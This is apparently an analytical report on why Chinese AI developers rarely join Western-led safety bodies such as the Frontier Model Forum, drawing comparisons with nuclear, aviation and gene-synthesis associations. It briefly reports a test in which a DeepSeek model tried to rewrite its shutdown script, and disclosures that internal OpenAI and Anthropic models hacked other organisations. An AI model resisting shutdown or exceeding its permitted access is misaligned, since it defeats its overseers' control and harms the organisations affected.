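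Passing also did little to help Huawei and ZTE in Washington. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission voted unanimously to stop approving new equipment from both companies and three other Chinese manufacturers, ASIS International reported. An audit can show that a company writes careful code, but American officials were worried about what Beijing might order the company to do later, perhaps through a software update that no laboratory had tested. A common test for AI models would have the same weakness. It could show that a Chinese model refuses dangerous requests as reliably as an American one, but not whether its developer would keep another company's secrets.

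### Nuclear power: confidential inspections by competitors' staff

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) comes closest to being a demanding safety body with full Chinese membership. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, and nearly every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant is a member. The Chinese members include the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and China General Nuclear (CGN). WANO's head office is in London, and it has added an office in Shanghai to its older regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

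WANO members share plant performance data and reports of accidents and near misses. They also open their plants to peer review. A team of experienced staff, mostly from other operators, spends two or three weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing what they see with WANO's written standards. Reviewers might notice that a control-room crew silences alarms before finding the cause, or that workers skip steps in a maintenance procedure. They discuss the problems with the managers, and a smaller team usually returns later to check on progress. Chinese plants go through the same process as French or American ones, and Chinese engineers serve on review teams abroad.

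WANO keeps the reports confidential so that staff will admit mistakes they would hide from a regulator or a journalist. It cannot fine an operator or close a plant. If managers ignore a serious problem, WANO can take it to the chief executive and then to the company's board. It can expel the company as a last resort, but that would end inspections at the plant that most needed them.

The evidence that WANO's reviews work is encouraging but incomplete. WANO's own figures show that unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell by more than half during the 1990s. Stricter regulators and better equipment must have contributed too, and outsiders cannot read the reviews to compare them with later accidents. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 exposed a serious gap in the reviews. The plant's owner was a member, but the reviews concentrated on how people ran a plant, not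 on whether its design could survive a large tsunami. At a meeting in Shenzhen that October, members agreed to review plants more often and to look at emergency preparations and some aspects of design.

CGN's membership is especially relevant to AI. The US government put CGN on the Entity List in August 2019, accusing it of trying to obtain American nuclear technology for military use, but CGN remains in WANO. American nuclear export rules help make this possible. They contain a general authorisation for advice on the safe operation of foreign civilian reactors under international safeguards, if the Department of Energy approves the work in advance. The US government thus wanted Chinese reactors to be safe even while it tried to stop China from acquiring better ones. There is no comparable authorisation for advice on the safety of AI models.

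### Airlines: an audit as the price of membership

Airlines must pass a safety audit to join the International Air Transport Association (IATA), whose members carry most of the world's airline passengers and include Air China, China Eastern and China Southern. The IATA Operational Safety Audit, required of every member since 2009, covers several hundred standards on matters such as pilot training, maintenance and the handling of dangerous cargo. Auditors from outside the airline compare its manuals with what its staff do. An airline that has a rule on pilots' rest but no way of checking their hours, for example, must correct this before it can pass. Airlines normally have to repeat the audit every two years.

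An airline that fails IATA's audit loses its place on a public register and eventually its membership, and IATA removed airlines that missed the original deadline. Commercial pressure also gives the audit force. Airlines often sell seats on one another's flights, and American carriers must satisfy their regulator that a foreign partner is safe before they do so. The regulator has accepted IATA's audit for this purpose since the programme's early years, so a Chinese airline that wants American partners has a good reason to take it.

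IATA reports a lower accident rate for airlines on the register than for others in most years. The audit may not account for all of the difference, because well-run airlines are more likely to seek one and to operate from countries with good airports and strict regulators. A fairer test would compare airlines' safety records before and after their first audit with those of similar airlines that were never audited. The audit also cannot prevent every disaster. China Eastern was an IATA member when one of its Boeing 737s crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board.

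### Gene synthesis: screening orders for dangerous DNA

Companies that make DNA to order face a risk similar to AI misuse, because a customer could order the genes of a dangerous virus. Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 to reduce this risk. One founder, GenScript, has its main production sites in Nanjing and an American head office, so whether it counts as a Chinese firm is debatable. BGI, a genomics company from Shenzhen, joined later.

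Every member, including the Chinese ones, promises to follow a common protocol, under which it compares each order with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. If a university laboratory that works on vaccines orders part of a dangerous virus, the company asks for evidence that the work is legitimate, and should refuse the order if the laboratory cannot provide any. Members also keep records of orders, and may warn one another and the authorities about suspicious ones.

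Enforcement is much weaker than in nuclear power or aviation. Members mostly run and check their own screening, and the consortium's main sanction is to remove a company that does not comply. A removed company can keep selling DNA, since few countries require screening by law. In 2024 the US government announced that federally funded researchers should buy only from suppliers that screen, which would have given suppliers a stronger commercial reason to do so. The Trump administration ordered a revision of the policy the following year.

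In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that they had ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, some in the consortium and some outside it, and that 36 had sent them. Screening might still stop less skilful customers, but a shared protocol clearly needs regular tests by people who are trying to defeat it. The experiment gives no reason to think that the consortium's weaknesses have much to do with its Chinese members.

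### How well the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear power and aviation have strong safety associations partly because of conditions that AI lacks. The table contains rough judgements on four of these conditions.

| Industry | One firm's accident harms the others | Outside pressure to join | Safety checks can leave out secrets | Military overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile telecoms | Slightly | Moderate, from network operators | Mostly | Moderate |
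| Nuclear power | Severely | Strong, from regulators and some insurers | Mostly | High in fuel technology, low in daily operation |
| Airlines | Moderately | Strong, from partner airlines | Yes | Low |
| Gene synthesis | Severely, after a deliberate attack | Weak to moderate, from research funders | Partly | High for a few sequences |
| Frontier AI | Probably, after a disaster | Weak | Partly | High |

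After Fukushima, Germany shut eight reactors within days and China stopped approving new plants for more than a year, although neither country's operators had done anything wrong. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about safety at the worst plant in the world. They also rarely compete across borders, since a plant in Guangdong cannot take customers from one in Georgia. An AI disaster might damage every developer similarly, and a model that anyone can download could do harm far from the country that produced it. But the lesser failures so far mostly embarrass one company and may send its customers to a rival. Until developers expect to suffer for one another's mistakes, they have less reason to spend money on correcting them.

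Outside pressure is easier to create, because governments and customers can apply it deliberately. American nuclear operators set up their own association after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and their mutual insurer covers only members and takes the association's assessments into account. Nobody offers frontier developers a comparable reward for joining the Frontier Model Forum. A Chinese developer would gain even less from joining than an American one, as Baidu probably did at the Partnership on AI. Large international buyers could change this by requiring the same independent audit of every model they use, as network operators can with NESAS. That would push Chinese developers towards a common test without anyone having to share secrets with them.

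Safety data and trade secrets are fairly easy to separate in aviation. An auditor who checks whether pilots get enough rest learns nothing about how to build an aircraft. Some AI safety information is similar, such as whether a company can stop a release, how many people work on testing, or how it responds when users report harm. Outside auditors could check these at both Chinese and American companies. But much of the Frontier Model Forum's confidential material, such as working jailbreaks, is more like FIRST's warnings than an airline's maintenance records.

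Independent auditors would solve part of this problem. They could test each company's model against a secret set of jailbreaks and tell each company only its own results. But a company usually needs to see a jailbreak before it can fix the weakness, so the auditor would then have to trust the company with it. Fukushima also shows the danger of excluding sensitive subjects from a review. An AI scheme that examined only procedures might be acceptable to everyone and still miss a dangerous ability in the model itself.

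The separation of civilian from military use is the hardest condition to reproduce for AI. CNNC has roots in China's nuclear weapons programme, but WANO can review its power stations without discussing weapons, because the skills that keep a reactor running safely are of little use for building a bomb. With AI, the same model may help one user to repair software and another to attack it, and a better method of controlling a model could make it more useful to an army as well as safer for the public. The nuclear authorisation works because officials can describe the permitted advice by its subject and where it will be used. An AI equivalent would have to specify which safety methods Americans could share with a Chinese developer, and would probably have to begin with those that add least to a model's capabilities, such as procedures for reporting incidents.

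## Why bodies with both Western and Chinese members have been rare in AI safety

Western and Chinese companies inspect one another's nuclear plants, so their limited cooperation on AI safety must have a more specific cause than general mistrust. They cooperate least where companies discuss the dangers of their own models, since no Chinese AI developer belongs to the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum.

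Five causes could produce this gap, and each implies a different pattern:

- **Law.** If American law keeps Chinese companies out, companies on the Entity List should be missing everywhere and unlisted ones should have little trouble.
- **Secrecy.** If members fear leaks, Chinese companies should be common in bodies that publish their work and rare in those that exchange secrets.
- **Rivalry.** If members want to hold back competitors, they should turn away strong Western rivals too.
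- **Politics.** If members fear criticism in Washington, they should avoid the Chinese companies that American politicians attack most, whatever the body does.
- **Weak demand.** If Chinese companies see little benefit, few should apply even where admission is easy.

| Body | What members share | Who decides on admission | Chinese members, late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Opinions and guidance | The board, which includes people from outside industry | None known | Admitted Baidu in 2018; Baidu left by June 2020 |
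| GIFCT | Hashes and warnings about attacks | In 2023, the four founding companies; now staff review the applicant, then members and the board confirm it | TikTok | Refused TikTok in 2023, admitted it in 2025 |
| MLCommons | Test results and benchmarks | Open to all companies, with fewer rights for those under some US restrictions | Probably Huawei and Lenovo | Seven Chinese founders in 2020; one Chinese company in the April 2026 speed tests |
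| C2PA | A published standard | Nobody at the free level; companies apply for general membership and need an invitation to the steering committee | TikTok, Huawei, vivo, some small firms | TikTok joined in 2024 and the steering committee in 2026 |
| PyTorch Foundation | Published code | Open to companies that pay; the board may exclude one only on grounds it applies to all | Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon, Huawei | Huawei joined in 2023, the others in 2026 |
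| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Not public, probably the six members' representatives | None as of June | No known Chinese application |

### Export controls and competition law

American export law does not forbid Chinese firms from joining Western-led bodies. Huawei and Cambricon are on the Entity List and still have votes on the PyTorch Foundation's board. Baidu was not on the list when it left the Partnership on AI, nor was TikTok when GIFCT refused it, so the list cannot directly explain either event.

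The law makes some kinds of body much easier to run with Chinese members than others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of its July 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, says that material can count as published even if an organisation gives it only to members who pay dues, as long as any interested member of the public could pay and join. A body that selects its members cannot rely on this. The Frontier Model Forum vets applicants partly to protect its secrets, and that vetting makes it harder to treat anything it circulates internally as public.

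Uncertainty about the law can also keep companies away from meetings they could lawfully attend. The bureau received nine relevant comments on its previous standards rule, six of which were complaints that export controls were still discouraging American companies from taking part. One commenter expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting where a listed company might be present. Another warned that listed companies, if shut out, might not share the security flaws they discovered. In response, the bureau widened the exemption, but not enough to cover the Forum's unpublished jailbreaks.

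Unlisted companies face fewer restrictions, but the US government can impose new ones quickly. AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the Trump administration ordered in June that foreign nationals be denied access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. By July the government had lifted the controls on Fable, but only some "trusted" American organisations could use Mythos. A Chinese member of the Forum could not have helped test either model while the order covered it, although it could still have paid dues and attended meetings.

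Competition law is a weaker explanation because it applies to American companies too. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as price fixing, as always illegal. They weigh the benefits and harms of most others case by case. Sharing a test for dangerous capabilities would probably fall into the second group. A promise by several developers to stop work on a model that failed the test would be riskier, because it could look like an agreement to limit output.

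Companies have little official guidance on how far competitors can collaborate without breaking antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on such collaboration in December 2024. In April 2026, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be an AI "giant" but also wanted to make sure companies were not breaking the law by sharing information, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

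These doubts might make the Forum's members slow to admit anyone, but they don't explain why a Chinese applicant would do worse than a French one. Competition law can even count against exclusion, because courts sometimes find an illegal boycott when a group of competitors shuts out a rival, chiefly if the rival needs something the group controls. But a Chinese developer would probably struggle to show that it needs the Forum's warnings to compete.

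### Secrecy

The best test of the secrecy explanation comes from outside AI. In 2019, bodies that publish standards or research soon restored Huawei's rights after suspending them, while FIRST, which circulates warnings about cyberattacks, apparently never did. The company, the legal trigger and the year were the same, and the most obvious difference between the bodies was the kind of information they shared. But FIRST may have acted only out of legal caution, so its example does not show whether its members distrusted Huawei.

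The GIFCT case better separates the effects of law and trust. TikTok was not on the Entity List, and it is hard to see how a fingerprint of a terrorist video could count as controlled technology. The board still refused to admit TikTok in 2023, reportedly over Chinese government influence. Secrecy can therefore be an obstacle even where export law is not.

GIFCT later admitted TikTok, which shows that the obstacle is not absolute, at least for material that would do little damage if it leaked. But a leaked jailbreak might work on every copy of a widely used model until the developer fixed the flaw, and a detailed account of a model's skill in biology could be useful for years. TikTok's admission is therefore poor evidence that the Forum's members would send a Chinese company their most dangerous findings.

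The Partnership on AI shared few secrets and still lost Baidu, its only Chinese company, but this does not contradict the secrecy explanation. Secrecy is a reason to refuse an applicant, and the Partnership welcomed Baidu. It failed to keep Baidu or attract another Chinese company, and a lack of secrets does not give a company a reason to stay.

### Competitors as judges

An applicant's competitors decided whether to admit it at GIFCT in 2023, and they probably do at the Frontier Model Forum, so rivalry could matter most at these two bodies. Chinese companies have had an easier time joining the PyTorch Foundation and MLCommons, whose rules give competitors less discretion over admission.

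But competitors do not always keep one another out. C2PA's steering committee, which includes Google and Microsoft, admits companies only by invitation. TikTok received an invitation in 2026, apparently because the other members gained more from its support for Content Credentials than they lost by giving a rival some influence. At the PyTorch Foundation, Nvidia sat on the founding board and Huawei joined a year later, although Huawei wants customers to replace Nvidia's chips with its own. GIFCT had also admitted Discord and Twitch, which compete with YouTube and Meta for people's time.

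GIFCT's treatment of Discord and Twitch suggests that rivalry was not the only reason for refusing TikTok. Rivalry may still have been one reason, because TikTok was growing much faster than most of GIFCT's members and threatened the founders' main source of income. No equally threatening American company applied at the same time to provide a useful comparison.

The Forum's membership is also hard to interpret. Mistral and xAI could be absent because of rivalry or because they chose not to join. The four founders admitted Amazon and Meta, two of their largest competitors, within a year, so they were willing to work with powerful rivals, at least American ones.

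### Political cost in the United States

TikTok seems to have lost one membership because of political pressure. NetChoice, an American trade association that lobbies and goes to court for internet companies, had backed TikTok against a ban in Montana and a Utah law on age limits. In May 2024, shortly after Congress passed the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business, NetChoice removed TikTok as a member. Tubefilter's *Facing Congressional pressure, an influential advocacy group ends its relationship with TikTok* (2024) reports that two unnamed sources told Politico that Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, had pressed NetChoice to act. A third unnamed source told Politico that NetChoice had learned that the House Select Committee on China planned to investigate firms with ties to TikTok.

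The two accounts are compatible, and both point to Congress. Tubefilter's *TikTok loses an ally* reports that TikTok's spokesperson also blamed Scalise, calling his tactics "a clear abuse of power that smacks of McCarthyism". The timing hurt TikTok because it was about to challenge the new law in court, and NetChoice had long experience with such cases.

NetChoice removed TikTok but kept at least one other Chinese company. Six months later, *Declaration of Bartlett Cleland in Support of Plaintiff NetChoice's Motion* (Cleland, 2024), which NetChoice's general counsel submitted to a federal court, listed Alibaba.com as a member but not TikTok. Congress was angry with TikTok in particular, and NetChoice seems to have removed only the member that was causing it trouble.

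C2PA admitted TikTok in the same week that NetChoice's decision became public. NetChoice exists largely to influence legislation, so it depends on the goodwill of legislators like Scalise, whereas C2PA writes a technical standard and badly needed a large social media platform to use it. The Frontier Model Forum is somewhere in between. It says it does not lobby, but its director testifies before Congress, and its members want the government to clarify how antitrust and export law apply to them. Admitting a Chinese developer could make those requests harder to grant.

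An incident in March 2024 shows how little contact it took to attract attention. A member of the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium, a government group that brings together companies, universities and non-profits to develop AI safety guidelines, added a volunteer to the consortium's Slack chat who turned out to work for ByteDance. Reuters broke the news in *US standards body says ByteDance researcher wrongly added to AI safety groupchat* (2024), within days of the House vote on the TikTok bill. *TikTok Chinese Owner ByteDance's Researcher Mistakenly Added to American AI Safety Group* (Dela Cruz, 2024) reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran the consortium, promptly removed the researcher, who was based in California.

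The institute cited misrepresentation under the consortium's code of conduct as its reason. It did not say that ByteDance staff were barred because their employer was Chinese, and the company was not a member of the consortium. The chat had about 850 users, so it was not a suitable place for closely guarded secrets. The incident is weak evidence about industry bodies because companies did not run the consortium. But a manager at an American company who read about it could reasonably conclude that inviting a Chinese colleague to an AI safety discussion might lead to news coverage.

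American companies now have a financial reason for caution too. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its 1260H list of what it calls Chinese military companies. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* counts 188 companies on the list and notes that a listing brings no immediate sanctions. But since 30 June, a related law has barred the Pentagon from signing a contract with any company that has a contract with someone who lobbies for a listed Chinese company. Covington's *New Restrictions on Defense Contractors Retaining Outside Consultants Will Take Effect* (2026) explains that the ban applies even if the lobbying has nothing to do with the American company, though a contractor that made reasonable enquiries is protected.

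Lobbying firms had begun to drop such clients before the law existed. The Washington Examiner's *Top lobbying firm retains Tencent as client despite links to China* reports that Akin, one of the largest firms, parted with Hesai, a Chinese maker of car sensors, in February 2024 amid rumours that congressional offices were refusing to deal with lobbyists for listed companies.

It is unclear whether the new law covers trade associations. The Department of War's official guidance, *Section 851 Implementation*, refers to a "lobbying firm" that represents both an American contractor and a listed company, but does not mention associations. If the law does cover them, an association that lobbied for both Microsoft and Alibaba could endanger Microsoft's sales to the Pentagon. The law should not apply to a body that does no lobbying. But the legal definition of lobbying includes research and planning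 for contacts with officials about almost any government policy, so the Forum's lawyers would probably want to check its briefings before it admitted Baidu.

Alibaba Cloud joined the PyTorch Foundation, an American body, about three months after the Pentagon's new listing of its parent, although the foundation's original board included Pentagon suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft. GIFCT's executive director named TikTok when describing the range of its members in CTC's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, an interview for a journal published at the US Military Academy. If association with a Chinese company always caused political harm, both bodies would have been more careful. The harm seems to depend on which company it is, how angry Congress is at the time, and how much the body needs from the government.

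### Weak demand from China

Few Chinese companies are known to have asked to join a Western-led AI safety body. Baidu is the only one known to have applied to the Partnership on AI, and none is known to have applied to the Frontier Model Forum, though neither body publishes its applications. Companies may also have decided against applying because they expected a refusal, in which case weak demand would be partly a result of the other causes.

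The dues are unlikely to be the main obstacle for large companies. Baidu's own results are a good illustration. Its revenue fell by 1 percent in the second quarter of 2020, when news of its exit from the Partnership broke, and its advertising revenue fell by 8 percent. But its net income rose by 48 percent to 3.6 billion yuan, or about $510 million, as Caixin's *Baidu Quarterly Revenue Dips 1% With Ad Sales Under Pressure* (2020) reported. If the fee was $400,000, as seems likely, it would have been less than a thousandth of that quarter's profit:

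$400,000 ÷ $510 million ≈ 0.08 percent

Baidu's managers may have decided earlier in the year to leave, before they knew that profits would recover. Even so, the company was still joining American organisations that offered it something concrete. On 30 June 2020, less than two weeks after news of its exit, the Open Invention Network (2020) announced that Baidu had joined. This US-based group gives companies some protection from patent claims over open-source software, which Baidu used and wrote in large amounts.

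Alibaba, a more recent example, committed at least $740,000 to the PyTorch Foundation, where it can influence software that its cloud business depends on. The Frontier Model Forum requires a three-year funding commitment, which would cost about $1.5 million at the average fee. Alibaba could easily afford this, and Alphabet or Amazon would pay roughly the same yearly rate. The benefit to Alibaba is less obvious. It could learn of jailbreaks before attackers used them on its own models, but it could not easily show customers or regulators in China that membership had improved those models.

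Beijing has given developers another reason to hesitate. AsiaOne reported that the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. According to one source, officials also discussed making it an offence under China's national security law to leak proprietary AI technology. It was unclear in July whether any restrictions would follow.

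If such a rule came into force, some of the Forum's activities could put a Chinese member's staff at risk. Members may warn one another that an unreleased model has shown a worrying ability. A Chinese engineer who did this might have to ask officials in Beijing first, or risk being accused of leaking a national asset. The American order on Fable and Mythos raises a similar concern, and companies in both countries could become unable to exchange the most useful information. But the meetings took place in 2026, so they cannot explain why Chinese developers stayed away before then.

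Chinese companies also have organisations at home that compete for their attention. The main ones differ from the Western-led bodies in who runs them:

- The **national AI standards committee** is state-run. According to Feng, in *Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent execs among Big Tech members*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set it up with 41 members, including staff from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek. It writes standards on testing, data and large language models.
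- The **China AI Safety and Development Association**, launched in February 2025, is a state-backed network that serves as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Universities and research institutes are its core, so it is not a company body either.
- The **World AI Cooperation Organisation** is intergovernmental. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*, reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and that it had 38 members a month later.

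The standards committee probably does the most to reduce demand for Western-led bodies. A developer that helps write a Chinese testing standard can influence rules that its own regulators and customers are likely to use. The Partnership on AI could not offer Baidu that kind of influence. The Entity List also poses no problem for the committee, so SenseTime and iFlytek can serve alongside companies that the US government has not restricted.

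None of the three is a direct substitute for the Frontier Model Forum. There is no public sign that Chinese developers use any of them to exchange working jailbreaks. A Chinese company could also belong to both the standards committee and a Western-led body, as Huawei does. The World AI Cooperation Organisation affects companies less directly because its members are countries, but it could make mixed membership harder if it becomes one side of a divided system. Stanciuc reports that the US government was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both the Chinese and American camps. Companies might come under similar pressure.

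All three were set up after Baidu left the Partnership, and the standards committee and the association also came after the Forum's founding in 2023. They may help keep demand low now, but they cannot have caused the low demand at the start.

### How far six bodies can support a general explanation

Simply counting the bodies reveals very little. GIFCT and the Frontier Model Forum run closed exchanges, while the other four publish most of their work. One of the two closed bodies has a Chinese member, compared with three of the four open ones if MLCommons is included. That looks like support for the secrecy explanation, but a pattern at least this favourable to it would arise by chance 60 percent of the time:

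9 ÷ 15 = 0.6

The six bodies form 15 possible pairs, and in nine of those pairs at least one body has no Chinese members.

The cases are not independent either. TikTok accounts for all of GIFCT's Chinese membership and holds the most senior Chinese position at C2PA, and Huawei appears in three of the six bodies. TikTok is also an unusual Chinese company, so its experience may be a poor guide to DeepSeek or Moonshot. The Frontier Model Forum is the only body of its kind, and all five proposed causes are present there, so its lack of Chinese members can't be used to determine which cause matters most.

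The details of each case are better evidence than the totals. They count most clearly against the idea that American law forbids membership, since companies on the Entity List hold board seats. They also give fairly good support for two obstacles, one in open bodies and one in closed bodies. Chinese companies can usually join open bodies, and they do so when they expect a practical benefit, such as better software for their chips. Weak interest among Chinese companies is the most likely reason the Partnership on AI has none as members. In closed bodies, existing members have to trust the newcomer, and GIFCT's first decision on TikTok shows that they may not. The same four companies had reason both to fear Beijing and to see TikTok as a commercial rival, so the evidence cannot separate the two motives in that decision.

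New cases could help separate the causes. If the Forum admitted Mistral and later refused a Chinese developer with similar safety practices, a general dislike of competitors would be a less convincing explanation. If the Partnership on AI's board rejected a Chinese applicant, politics would look more important there than weak demand. The Forum could also publish the number of applications from each region without naming the companies, which would show whether Chinese developers are being refused or have never applied.

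## Should Chinese developers be admitted to the Frontier Model Forum?

Nobody appears to have published a full argument for or against admitting a Chinese company to the Frontier Model Forum. People have debated more actively whether the American and Chinese governments should exchange information about AI risks, and much of the reasoning also applies to companies. The cases for and against admission below are reconstructions, mostly from that debate. They offer good reasons to share some safety information with some Chinese developers, but full membership is hard to defend while members use the Forum to exchange information about weaknesses they have not yet fixed.

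### Proposals that come close

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues for regular meetings between technical experts from the two governments. Each side would explain how it tests models for dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and how it reduces those dangers. Neither side's precautions would depend on the other's. The paper proposes keeping Chinese access to American models off the agenda.

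The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes an emergency line between the U.S. and Chinese governments and a working group that could include AI companies from both countries. It also calls for both countries to publish their latest research on alignment (making models do what people intend) and control (limiting the harm from models that do not).

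The US government has suggested something fairly close to admission. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, it floated the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks that use AI. The Forum's members already share information about such attacks. But laboratories could cooperate without using the Forum, and no official is known to have proposed admitting Chinese developers to it.

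### The case for admission

Advocates of admission need to show that Chinese models are advanced enough to carry the same risks as American ones, and that these risks cross borders. They also need to show that membership would teach Chinese developers something useful, and that at least one of those developers meets the Forum's criteria.

Chinese models are now close to the best American ones. In November 2026, Alibaba said its new Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding benchmarks and beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, "unavoidable" in the global market.

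One objection is that companies choose benchmarks that make their models look good, and that American laboratories have stronger models they have not released. The Forum's launch text, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, also defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. A company behind the leaders would have struggled to meet that definition, though the current one is less strict.

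But this part of the argument holds even if Chinese models do not lead the field, because a model's danger depends on what it can do. If an American model could help an amateur make a virus in June, a Chinese model that reached the same level in December would be just as dangerous. By then the American developer would have six months of experience to pass on.

It is also fairly clear that some risks cross borders. A criminal in any country can use a jailbroken Chinese or American model to attack a hospital in either country. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* repeats a warning that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing could affect the world as the COVID pandemic did. Beijing has reason to worry about American models too. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations. The Center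 for American Progress thinks China's leaders probably fear a rushed American model more than a Chinese one.

Chinese developers may not need to join the Forum to learn of shared dangers, however, because governments could pass on the warnings. In September the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (SecurityWeek, *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says*, 2026). But by early December the mechanism's status was unclear (Kanchwala, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, 2026). Most jailbreaks would also be far too minor to count as national security incidents, and engineers can fix them faster if they get the technical details directly.

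Chinese and American participants may also mean different things by safety. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that Chinese policymakers and companies concentrate on practical matters such as chip restrictions, model registration and content rules. A meeting might achieve very little if one side wants to discuss content rules and the other wants to discuss models that copy themselves. This is less of a problem for DeepSeek, at least, because its recent policy covers mostly dangers that the Forum also works on.

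It is harder to establish what a Chinese member would learn. Only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any release over the previous year, according to Concordia AI figures cited by Jewish World Review. This suggests plenty of room for improvement, but a company that publishes no results may still have run the tests. Digitimes cites a 2025 report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks, and attributes such secrecy partly to companies' fear of damaging market confidence. Joining the Forum would do little to remove that fear.

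Chinese developers can already read the Forum's publications. If American laboratories also published their latest alignment and control research, Chinese developers could learn a great deal from it without joining the Forum. The Center for American Progress thinks some of this research might be worth publishing even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build it into models that people download worldwide.

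Membership would therefore mainly give Chinese developers information that companies cannot publish, such as working jailbreaks and early findings about dangerous abilities. Their engineers could also ask other members which safeguards had failed, since companies rarely write up their failures. This information would be useful, but it is also what opponents of admission would be least willing to share.

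### What the Chinese developers have promised

Zhipu has the longest record of promises. It was the only Chinese company among the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. MLex (2025) reported that another Chinese developer, 01.AI, had signed by February 2025. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework in time for the Paris summit that month, defining the point at which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

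Zhipu does not appear to have published such a framework. By signing, it publicly acknowledged the risks, as the Forum requires, but applicants must also disclose how they evaluate and reduce them. The US government also added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, so American members might need a licence to send it unpublished technical details.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry group with close links to a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The companies agreed, among other things, to make particular teams responsible for safety, to test their models by attacking them, and to be more open about how they manage risks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared these commitments with the Seoul commitments and found enough agreement to offer "an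 informal pathway" towards international rules.

The alliance's commitments show that many Chinese developers accept the general idea behind the Forum's criteria, but not that any of the 17 signatories meets them. The criteria require published guidelines and evidence of working procedures. Companies also risked little by signing, because the commitments are voluntary and outsiders have no obvious way to check whether a company has kept them.

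### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek came much closer to meeting the criteria on 3 December 2026, when it published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, quotes DeepSeek as acknowledging that frontier models may already have the potential to cause systemic harm.

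The most unusual part of the policy concerns open weights. DeepSeek offers models through its own website and programming interface, and also releases weights for anyone to download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that each route will now need its own approval. DeepSeek will compare a new model with existing ones in each of the four areas of risk and put it in one of three tiers:

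| Tier | The model's ability in an area of risk | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis against "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a margin of safety |

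Judging each area separately is sensible, because a model that is mediocre overall could still be the best at finding software flaws. If a new DeepSeek model trailed the strongest open model in biology but matched the leading closed models in cyberattacks, it would be L1 for biology and L3 for cyberattacks. DeepSeek could not then release the model's weights without showing the margin of safety.

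DeepSeek will also test every model it plans to release as open weights without the filters that protect its online service. Those filters stay on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download the model do not get them. In a Concordia AI test reported by ChinaTechNews, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

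An ethics committee of at least seven people supervises DeepSeek's policy. Its members come from management and from teams including safety, law and product development, according to 刘's report for the business news service Yicai, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026). The committee invites outside experts when it thinks they are needed. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause a release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability. On paper, this meets the Forum's demand for a review that can delay or suspend a release.

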